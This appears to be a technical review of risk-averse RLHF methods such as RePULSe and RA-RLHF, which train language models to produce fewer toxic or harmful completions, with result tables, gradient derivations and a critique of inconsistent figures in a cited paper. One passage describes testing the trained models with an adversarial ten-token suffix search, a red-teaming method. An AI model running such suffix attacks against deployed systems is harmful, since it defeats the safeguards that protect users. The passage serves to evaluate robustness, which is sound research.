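The authors compared RePULSe with four baselines: PPO; a simpler policy gradient; the same gradient with extra penalties for low rewards; and RePULSe's own loss with candidates from π instead of a trained proposal. For each method, they plotted the average return, including the KL penalty, against the share of bad outputs on held-out prompts, over 10 training runs for SmolLM and 5 for Llama. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between the two, though for SmolLM mainly where bad outputs were already rare. The conclusions were similar when they measured CVaR instead of the share of bad outputs.

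They also attacked the trained models with an algorithm that searches for a string of ten tokens to append to a prompt. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 answers was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the evidence is weak because the test used only ten hand-picked prompts.

RePULSe's advantage depends on the other methods having little left to learn. Zhao and colleagues chose strong KL penalties so that training would come close to converging on their limited hardware. Under weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat the other methods when all had made two passes through the data, but it fell far short of them when they had made four. The other methods draw about as many samples in four passes as RePULSe does in two, so ordinary training used the sampling budget better while the model was still improving quickly. They expect RePULSe to win eventually with more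 computing power, but they haven't shown it.

A well-trained starting model may also be a problem, because it gives the proposal few bad outputs to learn from. The proposal is also a model trained to write harmful text, which someone could steal or leak. The authors consider this risk minor at their scale and note that anyone could get much the same result by training on the negated reward.

The classifier biases described earlier probably matter more here than in RA-RLHF, because the proposal will learn to write harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly scores very low, and training will suppress those sentences.

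### RePULSe compared with CVaR training

CVaR's tail is a special case of RePULSe's target. If σ keeps only completions that score below the α-quantile, without changing their relative probabilities, then σ is the worst α fraction. The updates still differ because CVaR weights each bad output by how far it falls below the quantile, whereas RePULSe's second term weights them all equally. Zhao and colleagues briefly tried a version with a fixed threshold and found it worse. They suspect that the proposal learns nothing when no candidate falls below the threshold, whereas the exponential version always favors the lower of two scores.

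The RePULSe paper describes RA-RLHF as close to its baseline that draws candidates from π, because both can train only on bad outputs that the current model happens to write. That baseline did worse than RePULSe, which suggests that RA-RLHF would too. But the paper does not test RA-RLHF, which has a different loss, uses a schedule, and ranks a batch of different prompts together. The paper also does not test the mixture policy, but predicts that this policy would perform about as well as the baselines in the two-token experiment, since neither of its parts learns to produce bad text.

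A developer could combine the two approaches by using a trained proposal to supply the rollouts for a CVaR gradient, with weights to correct for sampling from the proposal. The cross-entropy sampler does something similar with the conditions in a maze. For language models, this would extend the sampler's control from the prompt to the completion, but it would require training and running a second model.

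## Results on toxic prompts, fluency and average reward

Chaudhary and colleagues tested RA-RLHF on three text-completion tasks in a 2024 NeurIPS paper. It scored higher than ordinary RLHF on the hardest prompts in all three, with slightly worse perplexity where they reported it. It also scored higher on average over all prompts, which is odd because ordinary RLHF tries to maximize that average.

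### Three text-completion tasks

The movie reviews come from IMDb, and the Jigsaw comments come from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters labeled the comments for a 2017 competition, marking six kinds of toxicity such as threats, insults and identity hate. Chaudhary and colleagues used only the broad "toxic" label. For RealToxicityPrompts, they kept the Perspective threshold of 0.5.

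| | Movie reviews | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest prompt (tokens) | 64 | 8 | 32 |
| Longest completion (tokens) | 48 | 32 | 32 |
| Training examples | 25,000 | 36,973 | 57,983 |
| Test examples | 25,000 | 7,708 | 8,698 |
| Negative or toxic share, training | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Negative or toxic share, test | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Most of the experiments use the smallest version of GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. One uses GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. Both are old and small by 2026 standards, and neither is a chat model. A typical GPT-2 run on the movie reviews or the Jigsaw comments took 52 minutes. The authors did not test question answering, and they caution that results may differ in other domains and languages.

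They compared RA-RLHF with six alternatives:

- the plain model, without further training;
- the plain model with an instruction in front of the prompt, such as "generate non-toxic text";
- DExperts, which leaves the model unchanged but adjusts the probability of each token using two other models, an "expert" and an "anti-expert";
- the model after supervised fine-tuning on positive or non-toxic text;
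- ordinary RLHF, starting from that fine-tuned model;
- Quark, a fine-tuning method meant to make a model unlearn undesirable behavior.

In the slides for their talk, *Risk Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues argue for changing the model's weights. They say that decoding methods like DExperts need extra computation and are unreliable, and that how well instructions work depends on their wording.

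The experiments test that argument only weakly. Plain GPT-2 was never trained to follow instructions, and it also served as the expert in DExperts. The Quark models were ready-made versions of GPT-2 Large, so they had the advantage of size, at 762 million parameters. But only RLHF and RA-RLHF were trained on scores from the same classifiers used in the test, so the informative comparison is between those two.

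Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 three times per task with each of the two methods, using a different random seed each time, and evaluated all the models with a single test seed. The other methods have one result each. For supervised fine-tuning, a bug in the seeding code made every training run identical.

### Scores on the hardest prompts

For each task, the authors sampled 5,000 test prompts and selected the "tail", the prompts that scored below a cutoff. The table gives the average score of each method's completions for these prompts. Higher scores are better, and the ± figures are standard deviations over the three training runs.

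| Method (GPT-2 unless noted) | Movie reviews | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Plain model with instruction | −2.60 | 0.64 | 1.66 |
| DExperts | −2.64 | 0.42 | 1.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark (GPT-2 Large) | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| RLHF | −1.16 ± 0.37 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.56 ± 0.08 |
| RA-RLHF | **−0.44 ± 0.51** | **2.06 ± 0.06** | **2.83 ± 0.05** |

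The paper doesn't give units for the scores. They can't be probabilities, because individual scores go below −3 and the toxicity cutoff is +5. They are most likely *logits*, the raw numbers that a classifier produces before converting them to probabilities. The toxicity classifier, toxic-bert, has a separate output for each of the six Jigsaw labels. With the sign reversed, the logit for "toxic" is the log odds that a text is not toxic.

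On that reading, a text with RLHF's average score on the Jigsaw tail has a 15.6% probability of being toxic, and a text with RA-RLHF's average score has an 11.3% probability. On RealToxicityPrompts, the probabilities are 7.2% and 5.6%. These are not the shares of outputs that are toxic, which also depend on how widely the scores vary. The movie-review scores can't be converted in the same way, because the sentiment classifier has two outputs and its probabilities depend on the difference between them.

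Ordinary RLHF accounts for most of the improvement in tail score over supervised fine-tuning. On Jigsaw, it raised the score by 1.16, and RA-RLHF added another 0.36. The corresponding gains were 1.41 and 0.27 on RealToxicityPrompts, and 1.30 and 0.72 on the movie reviews.

The additional gain on the two toxicity tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard deviations imply that the gap between the methods is about ten times its standard error on Jigsaw and five times on RealToxicityPrompts. The gap is largest on the movie reviews, but the runs there are also the noisiest, so it is only twice its standard error. With three runs per method, that could be luck.

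The GPT-J experiment covers only the movie reviews, with one run per method. Plain GPT-J scored −2.67 on the tail, RLHF −1.51 and RA-RLHF −1.11. To save memory, GPT-J was trained with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, and the fine-tuned GPT-2 served as the reference model. The KL penalty therefore pulled GPT-J toward a model about one-fiftieth its size. The experiment shows that RA-RLHF can work on a larger model, but because of the small reference model, the small batches and the run that ended early, it provides little evidence of how the benefit changes with size.

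### What the tail score measures

The tail score is an average over whatever a model writes in response to the worst prompts, which are selected before any model has continued them. It therefore differs from the CVaR that RA-RLHF is meant to raise, which is computed over the worst outcomes. An advantage of selecting by prompt is that every method is tested on the same prompts.

The cutoff for a prompt's own score is −2.5 for the movie reviews and +5 for both toxicity tasks. If the scores are log odds, the "tail" in the toxicity tasks includes prompts that the classifier considers as little as 0.7% likely to be toxic.

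Chaudhary and colleagues don't report what share of the prompts falls below the toxicity cutoff, but their other results allow an estimate. In a separate single-run table for RealToxicityPrompts, plain GPT-2 averages 3.58 over all prompts and 1.62 over those below the cutoff. The share below the cutoff would be 55% if GPT-2's continuations of the remaining prompts averaged 6, 42% if they averaged 5, and 64% if they averaged 7. A share of roughly half would be unsurprising, since half the test examples are toxic by design.

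The movie-review cutoff is stricter, but it doesn't isolate rare cases either. In the full test set, 1,822 of the 25,000 prompts score below −2.8, so at least 7% are in the tail. Toxic prompts may well be rare among real users' requests, as the authors assume. If so, the test measures how well the model handles a type of prompt that is rare in use but common in the test set, rather than how often the model produces a rare bad completion.

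An average over completions can't settle that second question, for the same reason that average reward can't. Suppose a model writes 100 continuations of tail prompts, and the 80 harmless ones score 3.0 while the 20 toxic ones score −3.5. The average is 1.70, about the same as RLHF's on Jigsaw. If the harmless scores rise to 3.45 and the toxic scores don't change, the average becomes 2.06, which is RA-RLHF's result. The average would also become 2.06 if both scores stayed the same but the number of toxic continuations fell from 20 to between 14 and 15. Only the second change makes the model safer, but both give the same tail score.

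The paper's histograms show the whole distribution of scores shifting toward positive or non-toxic text, with the largest shift under RA-RLHF. But the tables include neither the share of completions above a toxicity threshold nor the CVaR of the outputs. Either would have shown whether occasional failures became rarer, as would Gehman and colleagues' measure, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

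The classifier also seems to score the prompt and its completion together. According to the paper's discussion of output length, a model might repeat a word like "great" to counter the negativity of the prompt. Countering the prompt would help only if the prompt counted toward the score. A clean completion would then still lose points for the prompt's toxic words, and a model could gain points by writing text that outweighs them. This matters most for the movie reviews, where the prompt can be longer than the completion. It may be part of the reason even RA-RLHF's average reward there is below zero.

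Toxic-bert both supplied the training reward and graded the test. It does well on human comments: on the Jigsaw competition it reaches an AUC of 0.98, meaning that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 98% of the time. But training rewards a model for producing text that the classifier rates as harmless, even when the rating is wrong, and the same errors then raise the test score. RLHF benefits from this too, so the comparison between the methods isn't necessarily unfair. Still, RA-RLHF puts more weight on the lowest scores, and if it is better at exploiting errors there, this test will count that as an improvement. Checking this would require a second classifier or human raters. Liu and colleagues later added a language model as a second judge, but they didn't include ordinary RLHF in the comparison.

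### Perplexity, diversity and length

Focusing training on bad outputs could make a model less fluent. The main check for this was perplexity, measured on fixed test examples of positive or non-toxic text. A perplexity of 44 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if 44 tokens were equally likely.

| Model | Movie reviews, GPT-2 | RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | Movie reviews, GPT-J |
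|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43.96 | 174.11 | 21.58 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.64 | 122.79 | not reported |
| RLHF | 44.32 ± 0.36 | 147.26 | 22.13 |
| RA-RLHF | 47.39 ± 0.93 | 155.23 | 23.03 |

RA-RLHF's perplexity is 7%, 5% and 4% higher than RLHF's in the three experiments. RLHF itself raised perplexity above that of the fine-tuned GPT-2 it started from, by 12% on the movie reviews and 20% on RealToxicityPrompts. Chaudhary and colleagues write that perplexity on Jigsaw stayed below that of plain GPT-2, but they give no figures for this.

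They suggest that the small increase comes from more aggressive changes to the model. A more positive tone does not fully explain it. The test text is itself positive or non-toxic, so a model that had only learned to write more such text should predict it better, as the model did after supervised fine-tuning. After training with either reinforcement learning method, the model predicted it worse, so both methods must also have changed something else.

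Perplexity was measured on text written by people, so it shows how well a model still predicts human writing, but not whether the model's own writing is coherent. The published samples raise some doubt about that coherence. One movie-review prompt ends "This movie was awful. The plot was stupid. The acting". RA-RLHF continued with "was fantastic and I loved", then praised the film in loosely connected sentences, and scored 0.69. RLHF's continuation scored −1.50 and is no easier to follow. Another prompt calls a television film horrendous, cheap and boring, and RA-RLHF's continuation describes a good comedy.

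RA-RLHF did better than RLHF on the Jigsaw prompt "YEC is a stupid, unthinking", which RLHF continued with more abuse. RA-RLHF's continuation, which scores 0.49, begins "decision. Be accountable and fix it", turning the insult into criticism of a decision. These hand-picked examples can't show how common such continuations are, but the movie reviews show that a sentiment reward can favor text that contradicts its opening, because the reward doesn't measure coherence.

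For diversity, the authors used Dist-*n*, the number of different sequences of *n* words divided by the length of the text. The results for single words, pairs and triples are:

| Task | Method | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | RLHF | 0.887 | 0.966 | 0.945 |
| | RA-RLHF | 0.874 | 0.966 | 0.947 |
| Jigsaw | RLHF | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.887 |
| | RA-RLHF | 0.913 | 0.956 | 0.922 |
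| RealToxicityPrompts | RLHF | 0.912 | 0.956 | 0.921 |
| | RA-RLHF | 0.905 | 0.956 | 0.922 |

RA-RLHF repeats single words slightly more often than RLHF, but its word pairs and triples are as varied, and on Jigsaw they are more varied. Values around 0.9 for single words are possible only if Dist-*n* is computed on each short completion separately, since a large collection of English text constantly repeats common words. Dist-*n* therefore detects repetition within a completion but not across completions, so a model that answered every toxic prompt with the same polite sentence would score well.

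A model could also avoid toxicity by writing very little, but RA-RLHF generated about as many tokens as RLHF or more during training, which rules this out. The paper also cites the token counts as evidence that the model doesn't just repeat a positive word. Repetitive text can be just as long as varied text, though, so the Dist-1 values are better evidence of this.

### Why the average reward also rose

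Two tables in the paper's appendix give average scores over all the test prompts, not just the tail. Each result comes from a single training run.

| Experiment | Method | Average, all prompts | Average, tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | RLHF | 4.29 | 2.44 |
| | RA-RLHF | 4.58 | 2.83 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | RLHF | 1.01 | −1.51 |
| | RA-RLHF | 1.24 | −1.11 |

Training on the lowest-reward outputs should raise their reward at some cost to the average. If ordinary RLHF reached its optimum, no other model equally far from the reference model could have a higher average reward on the training prompts. RA-RLHF can therefore have a higher average reward on the test only if it moved further from the reference model, if ordinary RLHF stopped short of its optimum, or if the test differs from training in a way that favors RA-RLHF.

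Chance may account for part of the gap. The RLHF run in the RealToxicityPrompts comparison scored 2.44 on the tail, below the average of 2.56 over three runs in the main experiment, so it was probably one of the weaker runs. But the gap is in the same direction for GPT-J. In the paper's plots of average score against prompt score for GPT-2, RA-RLHF is above RLHF throughout on both the movie reviews and Jigsaw.

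The test mix also favors RA-RLHF. Toxic examples make up 30% of the RealToxicityPrompts training set but 50% of the test set, so the test gives more weight to the prompts RA-RLHF concentrates on. This can't explain the movie-review result, because the training and test reviews have the same mix.

A more general explanation is that the easy prompts had little room for improvement. A classifier's scores level off once a text is plainly harmless, and continuations of innocent prompts may already be near that level when reinforcement learning begins. Ordinary RLHF devotes part of each update to these prompts throughout training, while RA-RLHF gradually drops them. In the last phase of the Jigsaw run, RA-RLHF averages the PPO loss over 26 rollouts instead of 128, so each counts almost five times as much. It could then raise the overall average faster just by training on the prompts where the score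 can still rise.

The results only partly fit this explanation. On RealToxicityPrompts, RA-RLHF's advantage is 0.39 on the tail and 0.29 overall. If the tail contains half of the prompts, RA-RLHF's advantage on the other half is 0.19. For there to be no gain on the easier prompts, the tail would have to make up about three-quarters of the test set, which is more than is consistent with the estimate above.

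The movie reviews show a similar pattern. The advantage there is 0.40 on the tail and 0.23 overall, so the easier prompts gained as well unless the tail holds at least 57% of the test set. That is very unlikely, since half of the prompts come from positive reviews and only 16 of those score below −2.8. The hard prompts gained more, as the explanation predicts, but the easy ones were not at their limit. (Training on hard prompts may also improve easy ones, because the same network handles both.)

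RA-RLHF may instead have achieved its higher score by drifting further from the reference model, likely because the KL penalty applies only to the rollouts it keeps. The tables don't report how far the final models drifted, but perplexity gives a rough indication. On RealToxicityPrompts, log perplexity is 0.18 higher after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.23 higher after RA-RLHF. Over a 32-token completion, these differences add up to about 5.8 and 7.5 nats. The same calculation for 48-token movie reviews with GPT-2 gives 5.4 and 8.6. The published target for the KL controller was 6.

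A gap of this size, though modest, could explain all of the difference in average reward. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, one more nat of drift adds β points of reward. If it added more, the model would gain by drifting further. With β at its initial value of 0.2, the 1.7 extra nats on RealToxicityPrompts would raise the average reward by 0.34, close to the measured difference of 0.29. This is only a rough estimate, because perplexity measures how much probability the model has taken away from human text, whereas the KL penalty depends on the text the model writes, and β changes during training.

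Ideally, the two methods would be compared on average reward minus the KL penalty, which is what ordinary RLHF maximizes. The training curves include this quantity, and RA-RLHF's falls below RLHF's as training goes on. The paper attributes the fall to the missing high-return rollouts. The two curves therefore can't be compared, because RA-RLHF's covers only its worst rollouts and RLHF's covers all of them.

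Ordinary RLHF was probably also undertrained. Each GPT-2 run on the movie reviews and Jigsaw went through its training set only about once, using far fewer than the 2 million rollouts after which Ziegler and colleagues still measured a gap to the optimum. Chaudhary and colleagues tried several risk levels and warm-ups for RA-RLHF but report no similar search for the RLHF baseline, which used the same learning rate and initial β as RA-RLHF. A higher learning rate or a second pass might have raised the baseline's average reward.

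Undertraining can explain why RA-RLHF did better only in combination with the easy prompts, since both methods had the same number of iterations. If neither run had time to converge, the method that concentrated its updates on prompts where the score could still rise would be ahead when training stopped. With enough training, ordinary RLHF should catch up. More drift is a rival explanation. In that case, RA-RLHF would keep its higher reward however long both methods trained, because its effective penalty would be weaker.

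The perplexity results support greater drift more than the other explanation, but they don't rule out the other, and both could be true. Later results don't settle the question either. Liu and colleagues scored RA-RLHF models near the mean, at α = 0.8, and found that training at α = 0.9 gave better movie reviews than training at α = 0.1 but slightly more toxic continuations. Both differences were well within the spread between runs.

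The most useful experiment would compare the methods at equal drift from the reference model. A developer could train each method with several values of β and several seeds, measure every final model's KL divergence on all the test prompts, and plot average reward and CVaR against that divergence. If RA-RLHF's advantage in average reward disappears at equal KL divergence, drift caused the advantage. In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) treat deviation from the reference model as a risk. They judge their method, partly on IMDb reviews, by how well it balances performance against drift.

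If RA-RLHF keeps an advantage at equal drift, longer runs would show whether RLHF catches up. A third version could test the role of easy prompts by running ordinary RLHF without the highest-scoring prompts but training on every completion of the rest. If it matched RA-RLHF on both the average and the CVaR of the outputs, the benefit would come from choosing harder prompts, and a developer could get it without ranking completions.

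## Choosing the risk level and training one model for several levels

A developer who trains on CVaR has to choose the risk level α, the fraction of worst outcomes that the objective averages over. Chaudhary and colleagues used 0.2 for the Jigsaw comments and 0.4 for the movie reviews, and anyone who wants a different level has to train another model. Liu and colleagues instead trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can change the level with every request.

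### Why no single value suits every use

Liu and colleagues want a low α for medical advice, legal help and disaster management, where even a rare harmful answer may be unacceptable. They suggest a higher α for casual conversation or fiction, because too much caution can make a model less helpful and its text less varied.

The best behavior can also stay the same over a wide range of α and then change abruptly. *Burning RED* (2024) describes a toy problem in which an agent chooses to live in a red world or a blue one. The blue world has the higher average reward, but the red one is better at α = 0.25. The best choice switches from red to blue at about α = 0.8, and an agent trained at a range of α values switched there too.

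A developer usually doesn't know where such points are. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared risk levels from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, on a simple navigation task with adjustable wind. As conditions became riskier, the average result over all levels approached that of the worst level, so most choices of α were poor. The paper concludes that users could not easily identify the right value even in this simple setting.

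Other fields have no general rule either. According to Liu and colleagues, practitioners follow regulations or compare several candidate values, and studies of energy systems often use levels between 0.01 and 0.1. Some behavioral researchers estimate α by finding the value that best explains a series of people's choices. That would measure how cautious people are, but a chatbot may need a different level of caution.

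### One objective for many levels

The idea of giving α to the model is older than its use in language models. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) trained one network with α as an extra input, to avoid training a separate network for each level. Liu and colleagues write the same idea for RLHF as

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim p(\alpha)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\Big], \qquad Y\sim\pi(\cdot|x,\alpha)$$

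The distribution *p*(α) determines how often each level is used in training. Because the tail is computed per prompt and *G* is the net score, including the KL penalty, one policy is optimal at every level, as explained earlier. A perfectly trained model would therefore ignore α. In practice, α affects the model only because training is limited and has to remove some errors before others.

To find the tail, Liu and colleagues use the Rockafellar–Uryasev form with a threshold that depends on both the prompt and the level. A small *threshold network*, with parameters ω, predicts it as η_ω(*x*, α). The network averages the embeddings (numerical representations) of the prompt's tokens, adds α, and passes the result through two layers. The average doesn't depend on word order, so two prompts with the same words in a different order get the same threshold. A rough threshold is tolerable, because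 it can only underestimate CVaR. The policy, with parameters θ, and the threshold network then maximize one function together:

$$J(\theta,\omega)=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,x}\Big[\eta_\omega-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\eta_\omega-G)_+\big]\Big]$$

### The two gradients

The gradient for the threshold network is

$$\nabla_\omega J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\{G\le\eta_\omega\}\Big)\nabla_\omega\eta_\omega\Big]$$

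where **1** equals 1 if the completion is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose α = 0.1 and the model has written 32 completions of a prompt, so that 3.2 of them should be in the tail. If 6 are below the threshold, the factor averages 1 − 6/3.2 = −0.875 and the threshold falls. If only 2 are below it, the factor averages 0.375 and the threshold rises.

The gradient for the language model is

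$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\eta_\omega-\frac{1}{\alpha}(\eta_\omega-G)_+-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\{G\le\eta_\omega\}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\Big]$$

The first η_ω is the same for all completions of a prompt, so it averages out like any constant baseline. Without it, completions above the threshold have a weight of zero, and those at or below it have a weight of −(η_ω − *G* + β)/α. In the running example of ten returns from −3 to 6, with α = 0.3, a threshold of −1 and β = 0.05, the three worst returns have weights of −0.68, −0.35 and −0.02 after dividing by ten, compared with −0.67, −0.33 and 0 under the CVaR gradient derived earlier.

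The small difference comes from the KL penalty. When the model becomes less likely to write a completion, the penalty on that completion shrinks and its net score rises. This effect averages to zero over all completions, but not over the tail alone, where it acts as if every completion had fallen short by another β. In the toxicity task of Liu and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0 and trained models average about −0.1, so an extra 0.05 is not negligible. A standard PPO implementation would leave out this effect because it treats the penalty as a fixed part of the reward.

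### One iteration of the algorithm

With the published settings, each iteration has five steps:

1. The program draws 8 prompts and gives each one a risk level, chosen with equal probability from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
2. The model receives the prompt and the level and writes 32 completions.
3. The reward model scores the completions, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
4. The threshold network predicts a threshold for each prompt and level.
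5. The program updates the threshold network with the first gradient and the language model with PPO.

Training starts from the pretrained model, without the supervised fine-tuning that Chaudhary and colleagues used. Over 10,000 iterations, a run generates 2.56 million completions, about 70 times as many as the RA-RLHF run on Jigsaw. Each risk level gets about a fifth of them.

The program samples with a *top-p* of 0.9, meaning that at every step it draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. A slur that begins with a token outside this set never appears in the samples, so training can't penalize it. If the deployed model uses the same setting, the slur won't appear there either, but a user who samples from the full distribution could still get it.

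### What the theorems guarantee

The convergence theorem concerns a *stationary point*, where no small change to the parameters improves the objective to first order. Since *J* has corners where completions cross the threshold, Liu and colleagues measure the distance from such a point by the gradient of a smoothed version of the objective, *F*_λ. After *T* iterations with *B* prompts and *N* completions per prompt,

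$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F_\lambda\|^2=O(T^{-1/2})\Big(1+\frac{1}{BN}+\frac{1}{B}\Big)$$

The left side is a squared length, so halving the length itself could take sixteen times as many iterations. The paper's bound on sampling error in the policy gradient contains the same two fractions. With *B* = 8 prompts and *N* = 32 completions per prompt, most of this bound comes from the noise of having few prompts. Doubling the number of prompts would halve the bound, while doubling the completions per prompt would lower it by only 1.5%.

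A stationary point need not be a good solution. Without the KL penalty, a model stuck behind a wide tail barrier would be at a stationary point, because no small change raises its CVaR. The theorem also covers a randomly picked iteration, plain gradient steps, and completions drawn from the model's full distribution, whereas the experiments used the last checkpoint, PPO, and top-p sampling.

A second theorem covers levels that training skipped. Let *h* be the largest gap between neighboring training levels. If the model's CVaR is within ε of the best achievable value at every training level, then at any level between the lowest and the highest it is within

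$$\varepsilon+2Lh$$

of the best. The constant *L* limits how fast CVaR can change with α. By the paper's formula, *L* is at least the range of possible net scores divided by the lowest training level.

This guarantee doesn't constrain the results of the paper's own experiments. Their lowest level is 0.1 and the gaps between levels are 0.2, so 2*Lh* is at least four times the whole range of scores, and no two models can differ by more than the range. The gaps would have to be below 0.05 for the bound to rule out any result. Even with ε = 0, a developer would need at least 161 training levels between 0.1 and 0.9 to guarantee a result within 10% of the range. The convergence theorem doesn't supply a value for ε, as the paper acknowledges, and neither theorem covers levels below 0.1.

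In practice the gaps seem to matter much less. Liu and colleagues trained a second model on only three levels, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which doubles *h* to 0.4 (the paper lists it as 0.3). Its scores on held-out levels of a safety task fell by 0.02 to 0.05, well within the spread between runs. The score of a model trained on 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 fell by 0.18 at a test level of 0.8, which lies outside its training range.

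### Three ways to feed in α

The simplest way to train one model for several risk levels is to write the level into the prompt. Liu and colleagues start every prompt with a short text that gives the value of α and explains that a lower value means stricter safety. They then train the model to respond to this text.

The other two ways change the network's weights. For a selected weight matrix *W*, the model uses

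$$W_\alpha=W+\frac{\lambda}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{K}m_k(\alpha)\,B_kA_k$$

*W* stays frozen. Each product *B*ₖ*A*ₖ is a low-rank adapter, the kind of small correction that Chaudhary and colleagues used to train GPT-J. The model has *K* = 5 adapters, each of rank *r* = 8, with a scale λ = 16. A small gating network turns α into five positive mixing weights *m*ₖ that sum to 1, so the model blends the adapters differently at each risk level. Every *B*ₖ starts at zero, so training begins with the unchanged model.

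*Logit conditioning* applies this to the final layer, which calculates the scores of the next token. *Attention conditioning* applies it inside every attention block, where the network combines information from different tokens. The table gives the costs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, two open models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters:

| Where α enters | Extra parameters (70M / 2.8B) | Peak GPU memory, GiB | Hours per 1,000 updates |
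|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (RA-RLHF at one level) | none | 13 / 43 | 1.3 / 2.4 |
| Prompt | none | 14 / 45 | 1.4 / 2.5 |
| Final layer | 2.03M / 2.11M | 23 / 46 | 1.5 / 2.6 |
| Attention | 0.74M / 19.68M | 15 / 49 | 1.4 / 3.0 |

The final layer's adapters hardly grow with the model because their size depends mostly on the vocabulary, but they raise the small model's peak memory by 77% over RA-RLHF. Both weight-based methods controlled risk better than the prompt did. Attention conditioning was the best by a small margin, so Liu and colleagues used it for their other experiments.

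Training one attention-conditioned Pythia-70M for 10,000 updates takes about 14 hours, whereas five RA-RLHF models would take 65 hours if each were trained for as many updates. The conditioned model would save almost no storage over five separate low-rank adapters on one frozen model, because its own five adapters have almost exactly as many parameters.

### Testing each model at several levels

Liu and colleagues tested their models on movie reviews, on RealToxicityPrompts, and on Safe-RLHF, a set of questions about 19 kinds of harm. For each held-out prompt, they averaged the scores of the worst completions out of 64, which measures per-prompt CVaR directly. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported only average scores on hard prompts.

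The table shows scores for Pythia-70M trained with RA-RLHF at five risk levels and tested at α = 0.2 and α = 0.8. Higher scores are better. The toxicity and movie-review scores are based on probabilities, not log odds. A toxicity score of −0.105 means the classifier gives the worst completions an average 10.5% probability of being toxic, and a movie-review score is the probability of positive sentiment. A Safe-RLHF score is the output of a harm model with the sign reversed.

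| Training level | Toxicity, 0.2 | Toxicity, 0.8 | Reviews, 0.2 | Reviews, 0.8 | Safe-RLHF, 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.460 | −0.400 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| 0.1 | −0.105 | −0.086 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| 0.3 | −0.126 | −0.082 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 7.01 | 9.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.174 | −0.083 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| 0.7 | −0.238 | −0.084 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 5.47 | 9.16 |
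| 0.9 | −0.292 | −0.094 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

Training at a strict (low) risk level helps on all three tasks when the test level is 0.2. The worst fifth of continuations has an average toxicity probability of 10.5% after training at 0.1, compared with 29.2% after training at 0.9. The standard deviations over five runs are 3.6 and 6.3 percentage points, so the gap is about six times its standard error.

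At a test level of 0.8, strict training does not worsen results on toxicity or Safe-RLHF. Results are worse only on the movie reviews, at 0.79 after training at 0.1 compared with 0.89 after training at 0.9. The standard deviations of these two results are 0.25 and 0.26, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

On these figures, a developer who wants less toxic or less harmful text has no reason to train at any level above 0.1. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether a low α makes text less helpful or less varied, which is its supposed drawback. Their sample answers don't show that a higher α makes the model more helpful. When asked how to make poison to kill a boss, the conditioned Pythia-2.8B refused at every level. But at α = 0.8 it added that any attempt should take place under a licensed professional's supervision, and its score fell to −2.29, from 4.53 at α = 0.2. The answer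 at 0.8 is worse and no more useful, though it is only one sample.

### Inconsistencies in the reported figures

Some of these results are impossible as stated. For the movie-review model trained at 0.9, the paper reports a CVaR of 0.69 at a test level of 0.6 and 0.89 at 0.8. With 64 completions, these are the average rewards of the worst 39 and the worst 52, so the total rewards are 26.9 and 46.3. The 13 completions that are only in the larger group would have to average 1.49, but the reward is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1.

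The toxicity model trained at 0.9 has the same problem. Its scores at test levels of 0.4 and 0.6 are −0.191 and −0.121, which is possible only if some completions average +0.02 on a scale whose maximum is zero. So for each of these two models, the reported scores can't all come from the same set of completions. The models trained at 0.1 pass this check on both tasks, but the large gaps at a test level of 0.2 depend on comparing them with the models trained at 0.9.

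The standard deviations are doubtful too. The movie-review models trained and tested at 0.8 average 0.91, with a reported standard deviation of 0.24 over five runs. Five numbers with that average, none above 1, can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.2. The reported figure may measure the spread between prompts or completions, in which case the comparisons above that use standard errors don't hold.

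The appendix repeats the experiments with Pythia-2.8B and reports 84 average scores for the untrained model, the untrained model with a risk instruction, and the five RA-RLHF models. Every score equals the corresponding Pythia-70M score plus a fixed amount for each dataset, which is 0.05 on Safe-RLHF, 0.01 on the reviews and 0.005 on toxicity. For example, the −0.105 and −0.292 in the table above become −0.100 and −0.287. This regularity is suspicious because separately trained models of different sizes would not produce it.

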